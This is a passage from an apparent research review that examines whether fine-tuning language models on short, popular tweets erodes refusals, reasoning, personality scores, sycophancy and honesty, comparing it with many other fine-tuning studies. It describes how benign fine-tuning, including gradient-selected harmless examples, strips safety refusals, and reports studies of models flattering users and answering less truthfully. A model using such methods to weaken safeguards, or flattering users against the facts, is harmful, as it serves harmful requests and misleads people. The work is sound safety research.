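Untreated versions of these models refuse almost all direct harmful requests. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave no harmful or partly harmful answer to any of 50 direct requests. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 5.1% of 1,840 prompts. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that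 Qwen2.5 7B gave safe answers to 94.8% of AdvBench requests. The prompts and judges differ, so none of these percentages converts exactly into a risk score, but they all suggest that untreated models would score near the bottom of the scale.

Alpaca is a plausible cause, even though it contains ordinary requests and helpful answers. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), the source of the judge's 1–5 scale, reported that Alpaca training made Llama 2 7B Chat less safe. The model's average rating rose from 1.05 to about 1.8, and to between 2.5 and 3.3 at a higher learning rate. Llama 3's starting average of 3.1 falls inside that upper range.

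Other data sets have similar effects. In *HyperSafe* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Xing and colleagues updated every weight, so their models had at least as much freedom to change.

If untreated Llama 3 8B scored close to 20, the Alpaca round raised its risk score by roughly 40 points. Adding three passes over popular tweets before the same Alpaca round raised it by another 27. After Alpaca tuning alone, RULER rose from 91.3 to 93.9 and ARC-Challenge without reasoning fell by 5.7 points. On this estimate, the largest loss of refusals in the experiment occurred without any training on tweets and with little loss of capability. This is better evidence that alignment erodes first than anything in the junk mixtures, but it concerns polite instruction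 data rather than engagement-optimized text.

*DataShield* (2026) compared Llama 3 8B's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, before and after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable in the activations, but the signal associated with complying shifted. This suggests that the tuned model can still tell the two kinds of request apart and is more inclined to answer both, which would explain why scores on knowledge tests hardly change.

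The tweet experiment therefore shows the order of loss only for the refusals that survived Alpaca. Those may have been the most robust ones, in which case the junk ratios understate how easily refusals are lost. Or they may have been so weak already that any further training would have removed them, in which case their early loss at half junk is little evidence about the effect of tweets. Qwen3 4B mostly avoids this problem because its starting score of 23.2 leaves little room for earlier damage. Its AdvBench risk doubled while it kept nearly all its measured capability.

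### Ceilings, chance and the judge

The share measure makes a decline look fast when a test is close to its worst possible score. At half junk, GPT-4o rated Llama's AdvBench answers about 4.45 out of 5 on average. Llama was already complying with most of the requests, so more junk could remove few further refusals. ARC-Challenge had no such limit, since 57.2% is far above guessing. This difference could explain some of the contrast between AdvBench's 101% and ARC-Challenge's 19%. HH-RLHF ended at 70.8, which left more room for it to worsen, so its 62% is probably a fairer estimate of how early Llama's safety declined.

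Chance variation is a more serious worry, because the paper has no repeated runs with different random seeds (the starting numbers that determine, among other things, the order of the training text). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how much results vary between seeds. In its most extreme case, a 1B Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A spread of that size, 9 points on a hundred-point scale, would exceed Llama's 7.4-point gap between junk and control text on HH-RLHF, but not its 20.8-point gap on AdvBench.

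The tweet experiment contains an accidental repeat. The control sets for the tests of length alone and of engagement selection differed only in that the first had no upper limit on popularity. Very few posts in the collection passed 500 reactions, so the two sets must have been nearly the same. Yet in the first version of the paper, Llama's AdvBench risk was 61.2 after one and 77.6 after the other, and the second figure is 68.0 in the revised version. Differences of 7 to 16 points between near-identical treatments are large enough to produce the rises and falls in the Qwen scores. They could also account for Qwen3 4B's 10.6-point rise after good tweets, though hardly for Llama's 22.4-point rise.

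The judge adds errors that may not cancel out. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a Qwen3 4B model tuned on multiple-choice questions began answering harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled many of those answers unsafe, although they showed a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. GPT-4o with a written scale may be better at recognising nonsense, but the risk of this error is greatest for the models that junk damaged most, so it could inflate the junk scores in particular.

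The choice of prompts can even change the direction of a result. In the same work, one Llama 3.1 8B model tuned on school mathematics became safer on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. The AdvBench and HH-RLHF results differ less than that, but their shares at half junk are 39 percentage points apart, which is a reason not to treat either as the speed at which "safety" declines.

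### Junk ratio and training time

The junk ratio measures dose, not a model's decline over time. The half-junk Llama is a separate model, trained from the same start on the same amount of text. The other half of its training text was long control posts, which could have helped preserve the skills that RULER and ARC test. Neither the junk nor the control tweets give a model practice in declining requests. AdvBench risk might therefore have risen early because the control text protected reasoning but not refusals, even if junk alone would wear down both at the same pace.

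The learning rate also changes the order. At half junk, RULER had reached 52% of its final gap with the normal learning rate, 30% with a tenth of that rate, and 92% with ten times the rate, where the score was already down to 13.9. If the updates are large enough, retrieval can fail almost as early as refusals did. Xing and colleagues ran these variations only on RULER and on ARC without step-by-step reasoning, so it isn't known whether AdvBench risk would also have shifted.

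The same problem affects the paper's comparison of one, two and three passes over the text, its closest approximation to a time course. Nearly all of the loss on RULER came in the first pass. If refusals fell first, they fell within that pass's 1.22 million tokens, and checking this would require safety and reasoning scores from several points within it. The repeated passes also show how unstable a share can be when the gap between scores is small. At half junk, the share for RULER was 44%, 48% and 52% after one, two and three passes, while for ARC-Challenge without reasoning it was 57%, 108% and 61%.

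Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both safety and accuracy after each of five passes, for four small models that they tuned on questions and answers rather than tweets. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes and then became less common, while accuracy on the trained task kept rising. By the end, both 8B models were about as safe as at the start, so a comparison made only after training would have missed the earlier drop in safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* did not find this recovery; harmfulness in its four models stayed high or kept rising after the first pass. In both studies the increase in harmful answers came early, so the unmeasured first pass over the tweets is the most important part of that experiment for deciding whether safety fell before reasoning.

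## Would any further training weaken safety as much?

Further training on ordinary web pages raised Llama 3 8B's AdvBench risk about half as much as training on short, popular tweets did, and training on a random sample of tweets raised it about four-fifths as much. So a large part of the safety loss is generic drift, the change in behaviour that further training causes whatever the text. The extra loss from short, popular tweets depends on whether they are compared with web pages or random tweets, and most of it seems to come from the tweets' shortness rather than their popularity.

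### Web pages and random tweets

Xing and colleagues trained two more copies of Llama as controls, one on C4 (a public collection of cleaned web pages) and the other on randomly chosen tweets. Both copies trained on the same number of tokens as the earlier models and then went through the same round of Alpaca training, so only the text differed.

| Training text | AdvBench risk | HH-RLHF risk | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER |
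|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca round only) | 61.4 | 57.2 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long, unpopular tweets | 68.0 | 63.4 | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Web pages (C4) | 75.2 | 62.8 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 83.1 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular tweets | 88.8 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on junk text raised AdvBench risk by 27.4 points, and training on C4 web text raised it by 13.8. C4 also lowered reasoning scores by 10.6 points, about half of the 20 lost after junk, so the harm from web text was not limited to refusals. As fractions of each test's usable range, the losses after C4 were 17% for safety and 14% for reasoning. Retrieval scores fell by only 3.6 points after C4, compared with 22.9 after junk.

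The amount of generic drift depends on the training text. Long, unpopular tweets harmed both AdvBench refusals and reasoning less than C4 did. Junk raised AdvBench risk by 20.8 points more than those tweets, 13.6 points more than C4, and only 5.7 points more than random tweets. The paper's main comparison uses the long, unpopular tweets, which gives the largest difference.

Random tweets are the best baseline for measuring the effect of selecting junk, because a developer who scraped Twitter without looking at reaction counts would get something like them. Moving from random tweets to junk raised AdvBench risk by 5.7 points and HH-RLHF risk by 3.0. Two nearly identical control sets differed by about 7 points on AdvBench, so chance could account for either increase. Reasoning fell by a further 9.6 points, or about 112 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

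A random sample still contains junk. Posts of 30 tokens or fewer supply about 27% of the text in the collection, while popular posts supply about 3%. If brevity harms refusals, random tweets already include a fair amount of the harmful text.

The only control for the three Qwen models is the long, unpopular tweets. In two of the models, training on these tweets also produced most of the rise in AdvBench risk that junk caused, but little or none of the loss in reasoning. The shares were 68% and none in Qwen3 4B, and 82% and 2% in Qwen2.5 7B. However, junk raised Qwen2.5 7B's AdvBench risk by only 6.6 points, and the model's risk on HH-RLHF rose after junk but not after the control text. The pattern reversed in the 0.5B model, where the control text produced 20% of the rise in AdvBench risk and 44% of the loss in reasoning.

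### Short posts and popular posts

The separate tests of length and popularity come closest to testing whether engagement itself erodes alignment. In the full scores, brevity harmed Llama's refusals more than popularity did, while popularity did more harm to its reasoning.

| Training text | AdvBench risk | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 tokens, any popularity | 61.2 | 75.2 | 90.1 |
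| Under 30 tokens, any popularity | 89.8 | 65.2 | 73.2 |
| No reactions, any length | 64.8 | 70.7 | 83.9 |
| Over 500 reactions, any length | 71.2 | 54.1 | 70.2 |

The combined junk set, made up of short posts that had spread widely, had an AdvBench risk of 88.8, similar to the short posts, and a reasoning score of 57.2, similar to the popular posts. Few tweets in the collection were popular, so a set chosen only for brevity consists almost entirely of posts that few people noticed. Training on that set left AdvBench risk at 89.8, slightly above the combined set. Both risk scores are near the top of the scale, which could hide a small extra effect of popularity, but there is no sign of a large one.

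Popular posts of any length left AdvBench risk at 71.2, lower than the 75.2 after C4, but reasoning scores were 12.5 points worse than after C4. Length can't explain this, because popular posts make up 2.84% of the collection's posts and 2.86% of its tokens, so they are about as long as the average tweet.

Popularity was a better indicator than length of the effect on reasoning, but length made the larger difference on both RULER and AdvBench. The abstract's claim that popularity is the better indicator of the "Brain Rot effect" therefore doesn't hold for every benchmark. For refusals, these results give little support to the claim that engagement itself erodes alignment. Writing for engagement might still erode alignment indirectly, if it leads people to write more briefly. The marketing research that Xing and colleagues cite found that shorter tweets draw more engagement, but popular posts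 in their own collection were no shorter than the rest.

An inconsistency in the AdvBench figures should lower confidence in all of them. A random sample mixes posts with no reactions, some reactions and many, so one would expect its scores to fall between those for unnoticed and popular posts. They do on reasoning and RULER, but on AdvBench random tweets scored 83.1, well above both the unnoticed posts (64.8) and the popular ones (71.2). Posts with a moderate number of reactions could be unusually harmful, but it is more likely that the safety score is unstable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* recommends several training runs for each estimate of a tuned model's safety, and each figure here comes from a single run.

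Brevity might also matter because it increases the number of training updates. The researchers used a batch size of eight, so the model processed eight examples before each update. If every example was a single post, the short posts would have produced more than three times as many updates as the long ones from the same number of tokens. The extra updates could have weakened refusals regardless of what the posts contained. This can't be the whole explanation, because C4 consists of web pages, which are usually longer than tweets, yet it did more harm than long tweets did.

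### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training on Alpaca or Dolly, both public sets of ordinary requests and answers, weakened refusals. Xing and colleagues point out that such data differs from what a model sees in pretraining, whereas tweets are common there. Their results suggest that refusals can weaken even when the new text is of a kind common in pretraining.

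Researchers later studied which harmless examples weaken safety. Each training example produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the model's weights that would make it fit that example better. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples. After training on them, the model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

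*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested whether the loss of safety depends on a few bad examples or arises from harmless training in general. In one setting, choosing the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced the attack success rate from 83% to 54.2%. The rate stayed above 52% in every setting, after training on only 100 harmless examples. Choosing the data carefully therefore reduced the loss of safety but didn't prevent a large one, so removing a few bad examples may not be enough to keep a model safe.

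In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure, the size of each example's gradient regardless of its direction. They calculated it for the 15,000 Dolly examples before training, then trained models on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B originally gave unsafe answers to 3.2% of AdvBench requests. That rose to 15.1% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 9.8% after training on random examples and 4.9% after training on those with moderate gradients. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4%, 12.7% and 5.8%, respectively.

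The examples with the largest gradients stood out mainly for their short answers, which averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group and 201.7 for the group with the smallest gradients. Many required the model to classify something or pick a fact out of a passage. Bach and colleagues attribute the large gradients to a format mismatch, because chat models tend to write long answers and these examples call for short ones.

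This result may be related to how short tweets weakened Llama's refusals. The parallel is loose, since a tweet is not an answer to a request and the two experiments used different kinds of training. But the result shows that brief text can weaken refusals even when it isn't trivial, angry or popular.

Bach and colleagues also trained models on four data sets in a row: Dolly, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 44.2% of AdvBench requests after ordinary training and 18.3% after training on only the examples with moderate gradients. Its ARC-Challenge accuracy was almost the same either way (56.3 and 56.0). Selecting examples at random reduced the unsafe share to 31.9%, so part of the benefit probably came from training on fewer examples.

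Capability was not always so stable in these experiments. When ordinary training of Qwen3 4B moved on to medical questions, the model's accuracy on school mathematics dropped by 32.5 points. General tests such as ARC can miss such a loss because it affects a particular skill that the new data does not exercise.

### Medicine, law, finance and telecoms

Companies often adapt models to specialist fields, so training on specialist text is a useful comparison with training on tweets. In *SafeTune* (2026), training Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors reduced refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87.0% to 57.5%. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%. Refusals fell much more than accuracy even though the training text was neither trivial nor written to attract attention.

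Results for other medical models are mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The 8B model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and the 32B model's from 6.40 to 4.85, so the larger size did not prevent the decline. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the UltraMedical family of medical models was consistently safer than its general-purpose counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

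*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) provides the best evidence for a small effect. Paramkusham adapted small chat models to healthcare, law and finance, using three random seeds for each combination of model and field. Two of the models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, refused harmful requests before this training. Across the three fields, the share of HarmBench requests they failed to refuse rose by 3.3 percentage points on average and by 10.3 at most. Gemma lost more on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, falling from 53.1 to 46.2 after healthcare training.

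A mismatch in prompt format may partly explain the small effect. Paramkusham trained the models with an Alpaca-style prompt but tested them with their own chat prompts, which may have hidden some of the training's effects. He also updated less than half a percent of each model's weights, whereas Xing and colleagues updated all of them.

His first version reported that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training. The true figure was 10.2%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed the many refusals that the tuned model wrote with a curly one. A judge model like the one in the tweet experiment would not make this mistake, but measurement error alone can produce a large apparent safety loss.

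All of these studies used examples that paired requests or questions with answers. *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) also tested two public models that other researchers had pretrained further on telecoms documents, which is closer to the training on tweets. Their accuracy on telecoms questions had risen by 10 to 15 points, but both gave harmful answers to more than 70% of the requests in one general safety test.

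Those figures may not represent lost refusals, because the models may never have learned to refuse. Djuhera and colleagues describe continual pretraining as starting from a base model, before any safety training, and the instruction data that followed contained no explicit safety examples. Their tuning of Llama 2 7B Chat, which had already had safety training, is a cleaner comparison. Training on telecoms questions and answers raised its accuracy from 29.0% to 38.7% and its rate of harmful answers on the same general test from 5.0% to 36.7%.

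How a model learned to refuse also affects how much of that behavior it loses in further training. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), models that had learned safety during pretraining gave slightly more harmful answers after training on school mathematics, while the increase was much larger in models that had learned it only through instruction tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind. Models that received 500 million tokens of safety text near the end of pretraining kept more of their refusals through later preference training than models that received web text instead. The difference was 2.3 points in one repetition of the experiment.

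### Safety and skill across successive domains

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) adapted Llama 2 7B Chat to medicine, then law, then code, using 5,000 examples for each, and measured safety after each step. With ordinary LoRA training, the safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after code. The average score on the three specialist tasks rose from 38.2 to 62.7, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, slipped from 46.1 to 44.8. After the same training, Mistral 7B's safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 and its MMLU score from 56.3 to 54.9.

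The order of the fields made little difference to Llama's final safety score, which ranged from 40.5 to 44.9. Adding finance and science lowered the score to 24.9. No single field seems to have been responsible, as one would expect if the damage comes from repeated training rather than from harmful content.

The drop in Guo and colleagues' safety score doesn't directly measure how many refusals disappeared, because the score averages refusals on HarmBench, truthfulness on TruthfulQA and lack of social bias. Losing every refusal would lower the average by at most 33.3 points, so at least 14.5 of the 47.8 points lost must have come from truthfulness and bias. The starting average of 91.4 also requires a TruthfulQA score of at least 74.2, whereas the best of Paramkusham's three models scored 53.1 before tuning. Guo and colleagues may have scored TruthfulQA differently.

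Their remedy leaves the specialist text alone and restricts which changes it can make to the model. They first use 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that matter most for safe answers. During specialist training, they remove the part of each gradient that lies along those directions:

g′ = g − VVᵀg

Here g is the original gradient, and the columns of V are the protected directions, about eight per layer on average. The full method relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety. It also penalizes changes in the model's answers to safety-related requests and adds a short round of safety training if refusals fall more than 5% below their starting rate.

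With this method, Llama scored 85.2 on safety and 61.4 on the specialist tasks, the latter only 1.3 points below ordinary training. Most of the safety gain came from the projection. In its strict form, it raised the safety score from 44.2 to 79.6 but lowered the specialist score by about 4 points. Mixing 10% safety data into the training text raised the safety score only to 64.8.

The same specialist text therefore did great or slight damage depending on how the researchers trained on it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) similarly found that existing methods for preventing ordinary forgetting preserved safety while models learned mathematics, sentiment classification and code. Neither study tested raw social media posts, but both treat the loss of safety as a form of forgetting that doesn't require a special kind of bad data.

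### How much is left for junk to explain

The evidence for an effect specific to junk text comes from Llama. With the same number of tokens and the same Alpaca round, short, popular tweets left it worse than C4 did on all four measures, by 13.6 points on AdvBench, 8.0 on HH-RLHF, 9.4 on reasoning and 19.3 on RULER. Short tweets also raised AdvBench risk substantially, while long ones left it almost unchanged. Further training alone can't explain that difference, so the choice of text clearly mattered, even allowing for unstable scores.

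However, random tweets weakened safety almost as much as junk on both tests, and in two Qwen models the control tweets produced most of the rise in AdvBench risk. Training other models on medical conversations and telecoms questions weakened refusals by about 30 percentage points. These losses can't be compared directly with scores on the judge's risk scale, but they are large enough to show that training without junk can seriously damage safety.

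Generic drift probably accounts for at least half of the refusals that Llama lost after training on the tweets. Most of the rest varies with the length of the posts. Popularity is a much more likely explanation for the loss of reasoning than for the lost refusals, so on present evidence the engagement component of junk harmed a capability more than it harmed alignment.

The experiment did not include training on posts that were both long and very popular, which would test this directly. If engagement weakens refusals, those posts should raise AdvBench risk well above the 61.2 that followed training on long posts in general. Such posts are rare, and a million tweets should contain fewer than 400 if length and popularity are unrelated. But the public dataset that Xing and colleagues drew on has a name that refers to 100 million tweets, which should include enough of these posts to match the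 1.22 million tokens in the other training sets.

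## Do personality, sycophancy and honesty shift too?

Alignment, as defined here, includes refusals, a stable and benign character, honesty, and not flattering users. Xing and colleagues tested character with a personality questionnaire but did not measure sycophancy or honesty. After training on short, popular tweets, Llama 3 8B gave much darker answers, especially on psychopathy. About half of that shift also appeared after training on control tweets, and the Qwen models changed far less or became less dark. The evidence on sycophancy and honesty is indirect because it comes from other kinds of training.

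### What a TRAIT score means

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRAIT, a test built from 71 statements in two human personality questionnaires. The researchers used GPT-4 to help expand the statements into 8,000 short scenarios, each with a question and four possible answers. Two answers suit someone high in the trait and two suit someone low in it. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it prefers a "high" answer, so picking at random would give about 50. Two psychology professionals sorted a sample of 200 answers into high and low and matched the intended label 97.5% of the time.

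The scoring program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, without having the model write anything. It then swaps the letters for the high and low answers, repeats the question and averages the results, so a bias towards one letter should not raise or lower the score.

The scores still depend on presentation. Lee and colleagues found that, across eight models, varying the instructions switched the answers to 28% of the questions on dark traits between high and low. Reordering the options changed the same share, and paraphrasing changed 17%. The human questionnaire on the same traits was much less stable, with reordering changing 66.5% of answers. Many such changes probably cancel out over roughly 1,000 questions per trait.

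Models without instruction tuning tend to score higher on dark personality traits. The four pretrained-only models in that work averaged 27.0 on the three traits, compared with 9.3 for five tuned ones. When other researchers turned Llama 2 7B into a chat model called Tulu 2, instruction tuning alone lowered its psychopathy score by 49.8 points, so the untuned model had scored at least that high. A model can therefore score high on psychopathy without malicious training data, because it was never trained to answer like an assistant or has partly lost that behavior.

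### A large shift in Llama and small ones in Qwen

The table gives scores under engagement selection, with "start", "control" and "junk" used as before.

| Model | Psychopathy: start | control | junk | Narcissism: start | control | junk | Agreeableness: start | control | junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 13.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
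| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 30.0 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 55.9 | 81.8 | 79.2 |

Llama's psychopathy score rose by 73.5 points, the largest change on any trait in the experiment. But training on long, unpopular tweets raised it by 37.5 points, and training on tweets that GPT-4o-mini had judged accurate and thoughtful raised it by 23.6. Much of the shift is therefore generic drift. Xing and colleagues published no TRAIT scores for the models trained on web pages or random tweets, so it is unclear how much of the rise any further training would cause.

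Psychopathy didn't rise steadily with the share of junk either. It scored 39.7 with no junk, 39.3 at 20%, 29.4 at 50%, 74.1 at 80% and 75.7 at 100%, so nearly all of the difference between junk and control text appeared between 50% and 80%. At 50% junk, AdvBench risk was as high as with pure junk, while psychopathy was lower than in the control model. On this measure, Llama's personality changed at a higher dose of junk than its refusals did, closer to the dose at which its reasoning declined.

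Other traits changed at different proportions of junk. When half the training text was junk, 78% of the total change in Machiavellianism relative to control text had appeared, compared with 66% for agreeableness and only 8% for narcissism. The total changes in Machiavellianism and agreeableness were only 9 and 11 points, so these percentages are rough. Still, the differences make it hard to describe the result as one character gradually replacing another.

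Random answering can't explain Llama's result, because it would bring every score towards 50 and the psychopathy score went well past 50. Conscientiousness also barely changed, from 89.2 before the tweets to 89.8 after pure junk, so the model could evidently still tell the answers apart.

It probably does explain what happened to Qwen3 4B, whose psychopathy score fell from 21.5 to 2.1 after junk training. Before training on any tweets, the model scored 55.9 on agreeableness, 53.1 on conscientiousness and 48.0 on Machiavellianism, all close to chance. It is a "thinking" version, which Alibaba trained to write out its reasoning before answering, but TRAIT takes the answer letter immediately. After training on tweets of any kind, its scores resembled those of the other Qwen models. Control tweets also raised its accuracy on the easier ARC questions from 68.1 to 75.0 when it had to answer directly.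 Training on tweets seems to have made the model better at answering immediately, so the apparent improvement in its character is probably an artefact of the starting score.

Comparing junk with control text avoids that problem. Agreeableness was lower after junk in all four models, by 11.0 points in Llama and 2.3 to 2.7 in the others. Psychopathy was higher in all four, by 36.0 points in Llama, 7.8 in the smallest Qwen and less than 1.5 in the other two. Narcissism was higher in three models and Machiavellianism in two. The direction of these differences gives some support to the claim that popular, short tweets make answers darker, but the effect is large only in Llama.

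Selecting tweets by quality produced an odder pattern in Llama. Its psychopathy score was 46.1 after training on junk tweets and 25.8 after good ones, but its agreeableness was also higher after junk, at 82.0 against 70.6. At 80% junk, psychopathy was only 9.3. When Lee and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to adopt particular personalities, agreeableness and the dark traits moved strongly in opposite directions, as they do in people. Llama's combination of higher agreeableness and higher psychopathy therefore doesn't match a recognisable human type.

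TRAIT's psychopathy questions cover impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and low anxiety as well as low empathy. After junk training, Llama also chose the extravert answer about twice as often as before (54.1% against 26.4%), so it may have started recommending exciting or reckless options rather than cruel ones. Separate scores for each component would settle this, but the paper reports only the total, so the label "psychopathy" suggests more malice than the result can support.

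### Angrier tweets and darker answers

To see what might have driven these changes, Xing and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over 5,000 tweets from each training set. The short, popular tweets scored higher than the control tweets on anger (0.016 against 0.003) and toxicity (0.052 against 0.031), and used words such as "I" and "me" about four times as often. The standardised gap was largest for negative sentiment (Hedges' g of 0.55), smaller for self-reference (0.33) and anger (0.24), and smallest for toxicity (0.14).

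These differences fit the darker scores intuitively, since angry text might produce hostile choices and text full of "I" might produce narcissistic ones. The researchers call them only "potential mediators" because they never varied anger or self-reference separately.

Their own data also contain evidence against the idea. The tweets that GPT-4o-mini classed as junk were angrier, more toxic and more self-referential than the good ones, and the toxicity gap was larger than when tweets were selected by engagement. Yet Llama scored slightly lower on narcissism and Machiavellianism after training on the junk tweets than after training on the good ones. Anger also can't account for the 37.5-point rise in psychopathy after training on control tweets, which contained almost no anger. A direct test would match popular and unpopular tweets for tone before training. If the gap in psychopathy persisted,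 anger and negativity would not be the cause.

### Where sycophancy arises in training

Whether training on tweets makes a model more sycophantic depends partly on where sycophancy comes from. If it comes from training on human preferences, more raw text might weaken it. If it is already present after pretraining, some kinds of raw text could strengthen it.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories, 504 of them from the middle of pretraining. They gave each model a short moral story, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, together with a verdict that the model had supposedly already given. A user then disagreed, and the researchers measured how often the verdict changed:

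capitulation = P(change after disagreement) − P(change after a neutral remark)

The subtraction matters because weak models change their answers even when a remark contains no opinion. At the end of its first pretraining stage, the open model OLMo-3 7B reversed 46% of its verdicts after such a remark.

In most of the training histories, the models already capitulated to users before post-training began. OLMo-3's capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when its developers added text containing instructions and answers. But Apertus 8B's capitulation stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with instruction tuning. Post-training changed capitulation by a median of 0.11, sometimes up and sometimes down.

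Post-training did determine which questions a model gave way on. For Tülu-3 8B, using the version saved after preference training to predict the final model's pattern removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a sibling trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. After training on tweets, a model could therefore begin giving way on different questions while its average sycophancy score stayed the same, so a test would need to compare answers question by question.

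*No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger role for post-training by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. When a user challenged a correct answer, base Llama abandoned it 48% of the time and the chat version 72%. On open-ended personal questions, a score for validating the user's feelings rose from 0.01 in base Llama to 0.31 in the chat version, and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Gemma. The two accounts are compatible if base models already tend to give in, while flattering, reassuring replies come mostly from chat training.

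Sun and colleagues also found internal features linked to the model recognising that it is addressing somebody. Strengthening or weakening these features raised or lowered sycophancy in the chat models, but not in the base models. Raw tweets contain no chat format and no user asking for help, so training on them might weaken this link and make a model less sycophantic. Later instruction tuning, like that used by Xing and colleagues, might restore the link. Agreeableness fell in their four models, which also suggests less flattery, if anything, though choosing a kind action in a story is very different from agreeing with a mistaken user.

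Human preferences explain less of sycophancy than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted agreement as sycophancy only when it was inappropriate, such as endorsing a false claim. In three collections of human judgments, people preferred the more validating answer over the less validating one by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These gaps were often largest where agreement was justified.

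Training a small Llama model with an automated judge that rewarded values such as empathy raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points, compared with using a judge told to downplay those values. Without any training, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. None of this work used popular posts as training text, so it can't establish whether training on tweets would increase or decrease sycophancy.

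### Warm replies and wrong answers

An experiment on tone gives better evidence that honesty can decline separately from refusals. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the model replies in 3,667 message pairs from real conversations, making them warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the resulting pairs and then asked the models questions with checkable answers.

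The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals' on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages. When the user mentioned a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', so sycophancy rose along with inaccuracy. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

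The warm models mostly kept their general capability, scoring about the same as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU but none on GSM8K. The warm models also refused AdvBench's harmful requests at about the same rate as the originals.

To check whether any training on these conversations would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The change in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Generic drift therefore did not cause the effect, whereas it accounted for much of the effect in the tweet experiment.

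In four of the five models, an alignment trait declined while capability, as measured by MMLU, stayed nearly constant. If the wrong answers to medical and trivia questions came from lost knowledge, this would be a capability result, but the MMLU scores are evidence against that because MMLU also tests knowledge. These models still had the information, but gave correct answers less often when they replied in their new, warmer style.

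For popular tweets, though, the result is mainly useful for choosing tests, since AdvBench and a standard set of capability tests would both have missed the whole problem. The tone was also the opposite of that in the popular tweets, which were angrier and more negative than the controls. Ordinary domain training can lower truthfulness too, as it did in Paramkusham's Gemma model. A fair test of junk text would need questions like these, with the same control tweets for comparison.

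### Models trained to imitate social media users

Some researchers train models on social media posts to make simulated communities more realistic. For *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) sorted real users into 25 groups by what they had written, liked and reposted, and trained a separate LoRA add-on for each group. They didn't select posts for popularity, so their text resembles a broad sample of a platform more than a junk set.

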